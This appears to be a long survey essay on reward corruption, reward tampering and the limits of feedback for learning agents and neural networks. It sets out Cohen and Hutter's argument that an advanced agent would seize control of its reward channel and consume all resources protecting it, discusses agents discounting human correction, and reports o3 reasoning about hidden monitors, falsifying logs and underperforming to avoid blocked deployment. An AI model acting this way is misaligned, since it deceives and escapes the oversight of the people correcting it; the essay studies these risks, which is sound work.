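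Even then, a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward can do almost as badly as possible. If there are 100 states outside the laboratory and only two are corrupt, its worst-case regret is 0.99 per step in the long run. Suppose that after visiting every state it prefers state $s^*$. In another world with the same observed rewards, $s^*$ has the lowest true reward, the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest true reward, and only those two states are corrupt. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so it stays at $s^*$ in both.

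The result is about the worst-case world, so a Bayesian agent that gives such worlds low prior probability could still do well on average. The worst case matters, though, because an agent that looks for high observed reward will also find the errors that produce it, as the boat did. This makes the agent more likely to prefer corrupt states than if errors were scattered at random.

Randomising reduces the harm but gives the agent no more information about its evaluator. Everitt and colleagues take the idea of a quantilising agent from Jessica Taylor. This agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays in the one it picks. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the other assumptions hold, its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

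### Feedback from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues say the agent fails because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If corruption in the shower makes the reward there appear high, nothing the agent observes in other states can contradict it. They propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can also receive information about another state's reward.

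Their smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives a report of both rewards in each state. If both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both reports would be wrong and both states would be corrupt.

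The general theorem requires each state to meet at least one of two conditions. Either the agent can observe the state's reward from a place that is guaranteed safe, or it can observe it from more than $2q$ places, so that accurate reports always outnumber corrupt ones. With $q = 2$, five places are enough. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time, and the regret per step of the same kind of Bayesian agent that did so badly before shrinks to zero. In practice, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that agents learn values from stories, which can describe almost any state from almost anywhere.

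An agent that learns from people's behaviour can't always detect errors in its feedback. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that infers what a person wants by watching her act, but always misreads her actions in one of two states, so that she seems to be choosing to stay there. Her movements would be the same whether she wanted to stay and succeeded half the time or wanted to leave and succeeded half the time. If the agent thinks it is more likely to be reading her actions correctly than not, it concludes that she likes that state and remains there for good.

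The theorem assumes that an error depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. This assumption suits a faulty sensor but not a rater who is wrong about the subject. Suppose the proof-writing agent's explanations use so much notation that a human rater gives up and passes them. Five raters given the same explanation may all make the same mistake, because the explanation causes it. Asking someone to attempt an exercise after reading the explanation would be more informative, since the notation wouldn't help them solve it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions like the theorem's, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in the same way.

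### Is the reward about the goal or the signal?

So far the question has been whether the agent's feedback is accurate. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked what an advanced agent would conclude about where its reward comes from. Cohen and Hutter's short account in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

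Two hypotheses explain all of the agent's past rewards equally well. One is that reward equals the number on the box, and the other is that reward equals the number the camera sees. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera is. Other models are possible, such as one in which reward equals the number sent down the wire behind the camera.

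The agent can test the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the camera and the box. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, an agent that maximises reward will try to control what the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter argue that it could always use more energy and resources to protect the camera, and would eventually leave none for us.

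Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as humans do.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the distal model and against the proximal one.
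4. It can test the two models at a small cost, whichever of them is true.
5. If we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 concern what the agent comes to believe, while 5 and 6 are used to show that the agent could take control of its reward despite our efforts to stop it.

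Assumption 3 matters most for the agent's beliefs, and Cohen accepts that it sometimes fails. An agent that has only ever played chess would probably favour "reward comes from winning at chess" over a much more complicated explanation involving a computer on Earth that records wins. He thinks the simpler explanation loses this advantage for agents that do useful work in the real world, because they have to understand cameras and computers anyway. Even in deliberately optimistic estimates, he gave a 3% chance that the assumption fails for at least 90% of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid his argument.

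One of Cohen's interviewers suggested showing the agent during training that the paper doesn't count, by covering the camera ourselves and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". Cohen replied that the proximal model can accommodate the correction by becoming "reward equals what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button". The revised model fits the data as well as the distal one, though it is slightly more complicated. He thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such corrections could make proximal models too complicated for the agent to consider. But every correction reaches the agent through some physical channel, so there will always be a hypothesis that reward depends on that channel.

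Another objection, from Turner, is that a trained agent need not want reward. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, an agent that is repeatedly given new video games, and plays each one 50 times, has to work out what earns reward in each game and then pursue it. This is a good argument that such an agent needs a model of where reward comes from, but the agent could have that model without making reward its goal, like Turner's trash-collecting robot. Cohen expects an agent whose strategy works in unfamiliar games to use it in other settings too.

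Cohen points out that an agent can't run the experiment if it stops learning after training, and may not find it worthwhile if it cares only about the next few rewards. He also says he has designed a pessimistic agent that violates Assumption 2. He doubts that many developers will give up continual learning or long-term planning without a specific reason.

The agent learns a true reliability claim from the experiment with the paper, which is that its reward doesn't always match the number on the box. It can learn this because it has another way of knowing what the box displays. But nothing in its rewards indicates that the box is what its developers care about. The proximal model predicts reward better, so more data and more careful reasoning will make the agent more confident in it.

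### Treating the reward as a clue

If evidence alone won't lead the agent to its developers' goal, the developers might build in an assumption about how the reward relates to that goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent treat its reward function as an observation about what its designer wants, and interpret it in the context the designer wrote it for. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the key assumption is that designers tend to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by their true goals.

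Let $\tilde r$ be the reward function the designer wrote, $r^*$ a candidate for the true one, and $V(\tilde r, r^*)$ the amount of $r^*$ that an agent earns in the training environment if it follows $\tilde r$. The agent's posterior is

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \;\propto\; P(r^*)\,\frac{e^{\beta V(\tilde r,\, r^*)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\beta V(r',\, r^*)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the reward functions the designer could have written and $\beta$ reflects how carefully the designer chose. The fraction is the probability that a designer with goal $r^*$ would have written $\tilde r$.

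Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps with grass and gravel, and writes a reward function that penalises grass but has no term for lava, because the maps have none. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward function literally, it will treat lava as harmless. Under inverse reward design, it instead considers candidate reward functions in which lava is terrible, harmless or desirable. On the training maps, any given reward function has the same $V$ under all of these candidates, so the fraction is also the same, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay the same as its prior. If the robot also avoids risk when it is uncertain, it will go around the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this kind of risk-averse planning helped avoid harmful side effects in their experiments.

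The robot has stopped treating the missing penalty as evidence that lava is safe, but it hasn't discovered that its reward function is wrong about lava. This is still an improvement, and it would carry over to a grader that was trained only on explanations of short proofs and now has to judge a 300-page one. However, the agent must start with the right list of possible goals and a correct account of how designers choose reward functions, and the method doesn't test either.

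A further objection is that an agent that has learned a lot may stop accepting correction. An agent that is unsure of the true reward has a reason to accept correction, because the correction is evidence. Suppose it is 60% confident that a planned action is good, and believes that its designer objects to 90% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. If the designer objects, the agent should become 86% confident that the action is bad, and stop. If it had started out 99% confident that the action was good, it would still be about 92% confident after the objection, and would go ahead unless the possible harm was more than about eleven times the benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the problem of fully updated deference.

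If the agent's confidence is justified, it may be right to ignore an objection. But that confidence depends on the assumptions we built into the agent about designers and their goals. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent can become just as certain of a wrong answer, and it will then discount the objections that could have corrected it.

### Uncertain feedback at every level

Abram Demski set out a research agenda in 2020 for agents that never treat any feedback as final. He called it learning normativity, where normativity means how one should behave. His main example is children learning a language. The adults around them make mistakes, no grammar book contains all the rules, and even a native speaker's judgment about a sentence can be wrong. Children learn to speak correctly anyway, and some end up speaking better than their teachers.

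Demski wants a learner to be able to reinterpret feedback as well as doubt it. Suppose the developers tell the proof-writing agent that its raters have been passing long explanations without reading them. The agent should then give its past passes less weight. But the developers' remark is also feedback and might be mistaken, so the agent needs a way to learn how to interpret such remarks, then a way to learn how to do that learning, and so on. His later post *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* cites no-free-lunch results as a reason to expect the same difficulty at each level up. People can't give feedback on infinitely many levels, so he wants what the agent learns at one level to carry over to the others.

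He also wants people to be able to give feedback on how the agent reached an answer. If the agent passes a test by modelling reward as whatever the camera sees, its answers may be faultless, leaving only its reasoning to correct. In principle, we can correct a Bayesian agent's reasoning by deleting that hypothesis. But the agent doesn't generalise from the deletion. Suppose two similar hypotheses that treat reward as a signal have 30% each, and one that treats it as evidence of a goal has 40%. If we delete one of the signal hypotheses, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, so the other signal hypothesis rises from 30% to about 43%.

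We could add a second layer of hypotheses that predict which of the ordinary hypotheses people would reject. The agent could then generalise, but nobody could correct the second layer, which might be just as flawed. So Demski proposes a single layer in which hypotheses make claims about the world and also about how to evaluate hypotheses, including themselves. This brings self-reference back, because how much the agent believes a hypothesis can depend on how much it already believes it. An observation would directly change the agent's confidence in some hypotheses, which would then change its confidence in the hypotheses they evaluate. Demski says it is quite unclear how this should work, and that it seems to violate Bayes' rule.

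In 2020 he sketched one possible design based on quantilising, which means choosing at random among highly rated options. The learner chooses its outputs this way, and also its own scoring function, default behaviour and degree of caution. It looks for a distribution over all of these that another round of selection would leave unchanged. Many such distributions exist, some of them absurd, so the developers still have to steer the learner towards a good one. One reader doubted that people can give useful feedback at high levels of abstraction, where they often miss points that would be obvious in a concrete case.

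Another reader thought a couple of people working part-time for a few years could probably solve the problem of feedback on the whole process. Demski agreed that this part might not take long. He expects it to be harder to combine with the other requirements, since a solution to one may rule out the solution to another.

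## Which of these limits hold for neural networks?

Misleading feedback is a problem for every learner, however it reasons, because the fault is in the evidence. Most of the earlier theorems, however, are about formal theories, coherent probability functions, or forecasters that keep revising forever. A trained neural network is a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights usually stay fixed after training. The table compares each theorem's assumptions with the properties of such a network.

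| Result | What it assumes | Does a trained network meet this? | What follows for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem | A consistent theory that contains arithmetic and everything its axioms imply | No. It has no axioms, and its answers can contradict each other | It can give 0.99 to "my checker is sound", but it can't prove this to the checker |
| Tarski's theorem | Classical logic, and a word "true" that works for every sentence of the language | No. It uses the English word "true" with no guarantee of consistency | It can discuss truth in general, but its use of the word must break down somewhere, for example on the liar |
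| The reflection principle can hold | A coherent function on all sentences, which no program can compute | No | It has no guarantee of knowing its own probabilities |
| No program stays within one quarter of a coherent function | A program that returns a number for every sentence | Yes, apart from the limit on the length of its input | Some of its probabilities are far from coherent |
| Every deterministic forecaster is miscalibrated on some sequence | A fixed method with no random choices | Yes, unless it samples its answers | A grader that can run a copy of it can defeat it |
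| Logical inductors learn to predict the checker | Endless revision and enormous computing time | No | Only tests can show how well it predicts the checker |
| Equally powerful agents can predict each other | A shared reflective oracle, which no program can compute | No | It has to rely on a summary of its grader |
| Verdicts alone can't reveal a bad evaluator | Good and bad evaluators that would produce the same verdicts | Yes, if verdicts are its only evidence | The limit holds in full |

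### A network is not a set of theorems

We could try to apply Löb's theorem to a network by counting a sentence as "proved" whenever the network gives it a probability of at least 0.99. The theorem's proof then fails at distribution, the step that joins two accepted proofs into a longer one. A coherent agent that gives 0.99 to $A$ and 0.99 to "if $A$, then $B$" may give $B$ only 0.98, and a network might give it much less. The theorem's conclusion also fails, because a network can coherently give 0.99 to "the checker accepts no proof of $0=1$" and almost zero to $0=1$.

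*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false statements by language models, treats the models as formal systems and infers from Gödel's second theorem that they can't verify the consistency of what they generate. This overlooks that a network, unlike a consistent theory, can produce a contradiction and keep running. The survey also argues that a language model can't determine in advance when to stop generating, because no program can decide in general whether other programs halt. In practice, developers cap the number of tokens, so every run ends. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) is more careful. It presents a Gödel-style limit for systems that can encode claims about what they themselves can derive, and acknowledges that practical language models probably don't qualify. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) offers its comparison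 with Gödel only as a historical analogy.

Löb's theorem neither forbids nor justifies the network's 0.99. The network might output 0.99 because its training text contained praise for proof checkers, or because a grader liked confident answers. Justifying a probability requires evidence, and the justified value depends on the exact claim. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, so 0.99 would be hard to defend for "Coq's kernel has no soundness bug". But 0.99 is probably too low for "this theorem, which a mathematician proved in the ordinary way and Coq accepted, is true".

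The limit applies again if the network has to justify its confidence through a formal prover. Suppose the developers will rely on the network's proofs only after it has proved, in the checker's theory $T$, that the checker accepts no proof of $0=1$. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent $T$ has no such proof, so a correct checker will reject every attempt. The network could be right to assign probability 0.999 to the consistency of $T$ and still never pass. If the developers reward passing, the network can earn the reward only by finding a bug in the checker or a contradiction in $T$.

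*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) in effect describes a system in this position. The paper represents a generative system's reasoning as a theory, and assumes that the theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. The system solves a sentence if its theory proves or refutes it. Rosser's theorem, which strengthens Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, then implies that there is a sentence the system can't solve. The same is true of any larger theory that meets these assumptions.

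Majumdar also concludes that the system can't solve such a sentence by any means, reasoning that the sentences it solves by proof are among the tasks it solves. This doesn't follow, because the system might solve a sentence without proving it. For example, a network that answered "true" to the Gödel sentence $G$ without a proof would be right. The result therefore applies only to systems whose answers must be proved in a fixed theory to count, and practical language models mostly don't work like that.

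Majumdar's main theorem is that gains from enlarging a system must eventually shrink towards zero. It assumes that tasks come from a fixed distribution and that each larger system can still do everything the previous one could, so the share of tasks solved never falls. Since that share can't exceed 100%, the gains have to shrink. The theorem doesn't predict how good a practical system will become, because it holds both for systems that solve 50%, 75% and 87.5% of tasks and for systems that solve 10%, 11% and 11.1%.

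### A sentence that a network gets wrong

A limit on computable rules also applies to neural networks. If we fix a network's weights and prompt, always take the most probable token, and cap the length of the answer, the network is a program that always finishes. No such program can correctly label every sentence of arithmetic true or false, so a network that takes any such sentence as input must sometimes make mistakes or abstain.

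We can construct a mistake explicitly. Let $N(\varphi)$ be the probability the network states for $\varphi$. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence $D$ for which

$$D \leftrightarrow N(D) < \tfrac12.$$

In English, $D$ means "this network, given this sentence, outputs less than one half". As with the rigged grader, any number the network outputs is wrong by at least one half.

An outsider can settle $D$ by running the network and reading the number. The network can also settle it if someone later shows it the transcript and asks whether $D$ was true, because that prompt is a new input and $D$ is only about the original one. Getting $D$ wrong has no bearing on ordinary claims such as "the checker will accept this proof".

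Written out in arithmetic, $D$ would contain the network's weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, but a context window (the text a network can process at once) of a million tokens holds only a few megabytes, so the full version of $D$ doesn't fit. Only finitely many questions fit in a fixed context window, so some program answers every purely arithmetical one correctly, if only by storing all the answers. This program would be far too large to build, but it shows that computability alone doesn't force a network with limited input to make mistakes in arithmetic. We can make $D$ fit by replacing the weights with a name, such as "the model now reading this". Even if the network can't identify which model the name refers to, whatever number it gives is still wrong.

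Finite precision removes one way around these limits that earlier agents had. The reflection principle lets an agent be unsure about an infinitesimal difference, and a logical inductor's price can settle so close to a threshold that no permitted bettor can exploit the difference. A network that gives probabilities in whole percentages must output 49%, 50% or a number further from one half, so anyone can see whether its answer is below one half.

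Rounding can also make "the network's output" ambiguous. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Hardware may add the same numbers in different orders on different runs, so identical weights and text can lead to different answers. $D$ would also have to specify the order of the additions to determine a single output.

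Developers often have a network choose each token at random according to its probabilities, which is called sampling. This helps if $D$ is about another run on the same prompt. For example, if a network outputs 49% in half of its runs and 50% in the other half, every answer is within one percentage point of the correct probability, because another run has a 50% chance of giving a number below one half. Sampling doesn't help if $D$ is about the run in which the network answers it, because any number the network outputs is then wrong by at least one half.

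But we can also write a sentence about the chance itself, such as "this network answers 'true' to this sentence with a probability below one half". If that probability is 30%, the sentence is true and the network is wrong 70% of the time. If it is 80%, the sentence is false and the network is wrong 80% of the time. Whatever the probability, the network is wrong at least half the time.

### Can a network give the same answer to every wording?

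A network's answer depends on the whole prompt, so $D$ has to quote the prompt exactly, and each new wording needs its own $D$. A network that fails on one wording of a question might therefore get another wording right. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a program has to accept every wording.

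In their example, a patient needs a fixed total dose from two treatments, and the program has to minimise the treatment time. If one treatment delivers the dose faster, the patient should receive only that one. If the rates are equal, any split is equally good. A question can state a rate as a fraction, or as a computer program that prints more and more of the rate's decimal places. If we allow only one sentence for each problem, some program answers all of them correctly. But any program that accepts every sentence describing one of these problems, and always answers, is wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. This is because it has to answer after reading finitely many decimal places, and two rates can agree for a million places and then differ.

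Given a program's code, Bastounis and colleagues can write sentences on which it fails. For a MATLAB program, they can write $N$ such sentences, each at most about $3{,}300 + \log_{10} N$ characters longer than the program. The sentences contain the program's code, much as $D$ contains the weights. They argue that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to accept questions this long, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length. But a network with a fixed context window can't read a question longer than its weights. They also state that programs fail on shorter sentences, but no such theorem can cover every program with limited input, because one such program stores the right answer to every question it can read.

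Bastounis and colleagues also show that adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a randomised program judges whether the answers are right, and is correct with probability above one half on every problem in some collection. A deterministic program can then be correct on all of them by going through the possible coin flips until one verdict has more than half of the probability. They conclude that a machine can't be "almost sure" of its answers. This is true if "almost sure" means a guarantee for every question, but a network could still be right on 95% of the questions people actually ask and estimate that rate accurately.

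The proposed remedy is a program that takes a time limit and returns either an answer with a proof or "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single right answer. But no program can determine in advance which problems this one will never solve. The same limit applies to an agent that searches for a proof its checker will accept.

### Must language models hallucinate?

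In research on language models, to hallucinate is to produce a plausible falsehood. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model as a program that returns an output for every input, and compares it with a ground-truth function $f$, which gives the one correct output for each input. The paper defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one input.

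Xu and colleagues construct a function $f$ that no model in a given list ever learns. They number the models at every stage of training as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and the possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, then choose $f(s_i)$ to differ from the outputs of $h_0, \ldots, h_i$ on $s_i$, so $h_k$ is wrong on $s_k$ and every later input. A single model counts as a list, so every model has some $f$ that it never learns. The argument doesn't depend on the model's design or training data, and they conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world.

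The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The proof uses an $f$ that runs the models and then counts as correct an answer none of them gave. The capital of France doesn't depend on what any model outputs, and neither does an ordinary checker's verdict on a proof. Every model fails on some possible $f$, but this doesn't imply that every model gets our actual questions wrong. The theorem matters in practice mainly when an evaluator can run a copy of the network and choose its verdicts based on the network's output.

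However, no program can fully handle some fixed subjects. Xu and colleagues point out that no program can decide which arguments in first-order logic are valid, and that a model limited to polynomial time can't list all strings of length $n$ made from two letters, because there are $2^n$ of them. Some claims about a checker are similarly difficult. To find out whether it accepts any proof of $A$ with at most $m$ symbols, the agent may have to search a number of texts that grows exponentially with $m$.

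They exempt models that use databases, search engines or other tools, because tools provide information about $f$ beyond the training examples. A network that can call its checker doesn't need to have learned the checker's verdicts. The network and its tool together are still a program, so they fail on some other $f$, but we may have no reason to ask about it.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth for which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. But infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. If the $n$th question on a list comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, the questions after the 20th have a combined probability of about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any ground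 truth and any distribution of questions, a suitable training method makes the probability of an error as small as we like, given enough correct examples.

The number of examples can be huge, because these results assume nothing about the ground truth that would let a model generalise from one answer to another. They do assume that the training examples and the later questions come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail for evaluators, because rare errors can become common if someone studies the network and picks the questions it gets wrong, or if an agent has been trained by reward to search for mistakes its grader will accept.

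Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reply that a model may abstain. They describe a program with a database of answers and a calculator that never hallucinates, because it answers only a fixed set of questions and well-formed sums and otherwise says "I don't know". Xu and colleagues had already granted that a model that never answers makes no errors, but they also claimed that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. That claim is consistent with the database example, because the program would be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 was not 11. A network can also avoid error on $D$ by giving no number, since $D$ is then false but the network has asserted nothing false.

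Kalai and colleagues do prove a lower bound on errors for base models, which have learned to imitate text but have had no further training. Let $V$ be the set of valid outputs and $E$ the set of plausible errors. We can use a base model to classify texts by calling a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If this classifier is wrong at rate $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ on an even mixture of training texts and random errors, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

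$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. The database program avoids errors by having a large $\delta$, since it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does.

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A particular grader's quirks may be arbitrary facts too, so a base model that has read little about a grader may invent what that grader rewards. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Despite the title, they warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable.

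Scoring rules can discourage models from abstaining. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model does best by never abstaining, because even a wild guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. They propose penalising mistakes and telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. Abstaining is then the better choice when a model is unsure, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested often kept answering under such penalties.

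### Are networks' probabilities coherent?

The reflection principle requires a coherent probability function, and a logical inductor becomes coherent in the limit. A network with fixed weights can't be a logical inductor unless it assigns probability 1 to every theorem. If it always assigns 0.9 to some theorem, a trader can buy a share in that theorem for 90 cents every day and make 10 cents each time.

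A network's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, but they are probabilities of text, not of claims about the world. A network might give "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 when asked "Is the checker sound?", but "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.7 when asked "Is the checker unsound?" Each pair adds up to 1, but the probabilities of soundness and unsoundness add up to 1.2, and nothing in the network's design prevents this.

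Training on consistent text doesn't guarantee coherence either. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language that describes how objects are ordered, using 200 names and two relations that behave like "less than" and "greater than". The training texts were consistent, but the models' degrees of belief after pretraining were not coherent.

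Betz and Richardson suggest that a voting paradox may contribute to this. Suppose one text orders three objects as $a<b<c$, another as $b<c<a$ and a third as $c<a<b$. Each text is consistent, but two of the three support $a<b$, two support $b<c$ and two support $c<a$. A model that follows the majority on every pair ends up with the cycle $a<b<c<a$.

Betz and Richardson then had the models write texts expressing their current beliefs and train on those texts, which gradually made the models more coherent. When the researchers introduced a new fact, models that kept training on their own texts also adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. So a network can learn to be more coherent, at least in a tiny language. But this training gives the network no new evidence, and it could make a false belief about an evaluator more consistent with the network's other beliefs.

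Evidence on newer models is mixed. Freedman and Toni's results count against coherence, while Smolin and Wilder's suggest that a strong model's judgments about a single case are consistent with its decisions. But the theorems also require probabilities to be consistent across logically related claims, such as "the checker is sound", "this theorem is true" and "both". A model could act consistently on the probability it assigns to each claim even if those probabilities contradicted one another.

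Developers can test for such contradictions without knowing whether the checker is sound. If a network assigns probability 0.9 to soundness and 0.3 to unsoundness, the total exceeds 1 by 0.2, so at least one of the probabilities is too high by 0.1 or more. A network that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 passes this test but may still be badly wrong about the checker.

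## Do trained language models represent their graders?

Asking whether a network's probabilities about its grader contradict each other makes sense only if the network represents the grader. Turner argued that training by reward need not create such a representation, so we have to find out by experiment. Researchers have found grader awareness, meaning a model's internal or stated representation that its output is being graded, both in the reasoning that models write before they answer and in the models' internal activity.

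### What models write

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as hidden tests, rewards or monitors. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about those tests, rewards or monitors.

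Alignment tests check whether a model lies, cheats or hides its abilities. On a set of these tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, even though the training included no such tests. These remarks stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't simply learned to call everything an alignment test. An automated monitor for metagaming of any kind found more of it on both sets of tests as training went on.

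Longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a grader, doesn't explain the rise. In one scenario, the model has to log measurements that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

In another scenario, the model reads in its prompt that it is being evaluated and that a high score will block its deployment. In a second version, a low score will block it. Over training, mentions of evaluation became more frequent only in the first version, where the model has a reason to underperform. If they were just a verbal habit, they should have become more frequent in both, since both prompts mention an evaluation.

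Early in training, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario that observes or scores the model. In some cases it searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

The safety training that followed had uneven effects on metagaming. It fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples on an impossible coding task, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% where a high score blocks deployment. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may now keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which. Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample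 of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

### What does the model believe about its grader?

A model can correctly infer that it is being graded but be wrong about who is grading it or what they want. For example, it might recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but conclude that the test rewards obedience. METR, which evaluates AI systems, observed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya aren't sure this is a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios they examined most closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

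By the end of the training run, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to tell from the model's reasoning, in some scenarios, whether it thought it was in a test. In one passage the model refers to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" as if they were the same thing. In another, where the instructions forbid it to run code, it first suggests that nobody can know whether it does, and soon afterwards decides that they will know, because the code runs through a visible function. This passage supports both "the monitor will catch me" and its denial, so we can't read a probability for the claim from it.

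The written reasoning is also weak evidence of why the model acts as it does. In one scenario, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, it reasoned increasingly about reward and oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the reasons for such actions can't be directly interpreted from the reasoning. The published excerpts establish that the model can produce detailed hypotheses about its grader, but not that it settled on one and acted on it.

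### Probes

A model may also represent a grader without writing about it. At each layer, a network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of these numbers tracks some concept. One way to build a probe is to write $n$ pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, subtract the activations within each pair, and average the results:

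$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\big).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, and $v$ is a direction in activation space. A new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along that direction.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes of this kind for six openly available models from four families. They used 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted wording such as "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested the probes on real chats and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random test question as more test-like than a random chat, so guessing gives 0.5. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer.

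As a control, Heidari and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions. Their scores stayed near 0.5 at every layer, so an arbitrary direction doesn't separate MASK questions from real chats. But the control doesn't show what the probe's direction responds to, because the two sets differ in topic, style and length as well as purpose. Heidari and colleagues reply that each of their 16 pairs holds style and content fixed, so the probe is unlikely to have picked up such differences.

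One of their own results weakens this reply. For one model, Nemotron, they also averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in a prompt. In the middle layers, this average marked two other benchmarks as tests but MASK as ordinary chat. If the score measured whether a prompt was a test, it should have marked all three the same way.

The probes could also be detecting an association that the models learned from text. Exam questions, marking schemes and benchmark problems are common in writing, and a network can learn what they look like without any idea that someone is grading it. Heidari and colleagues' results for the Olmo models support this explanation. Olmo's developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, and the probes could already separate tests from chats in the base models, which had only learned to imitate text. The separation became clearer after the first stage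 of further training, on example responses, and then changed little. So a probe that separates tests from chats isn't enough to show that a model has a view about its own situation.

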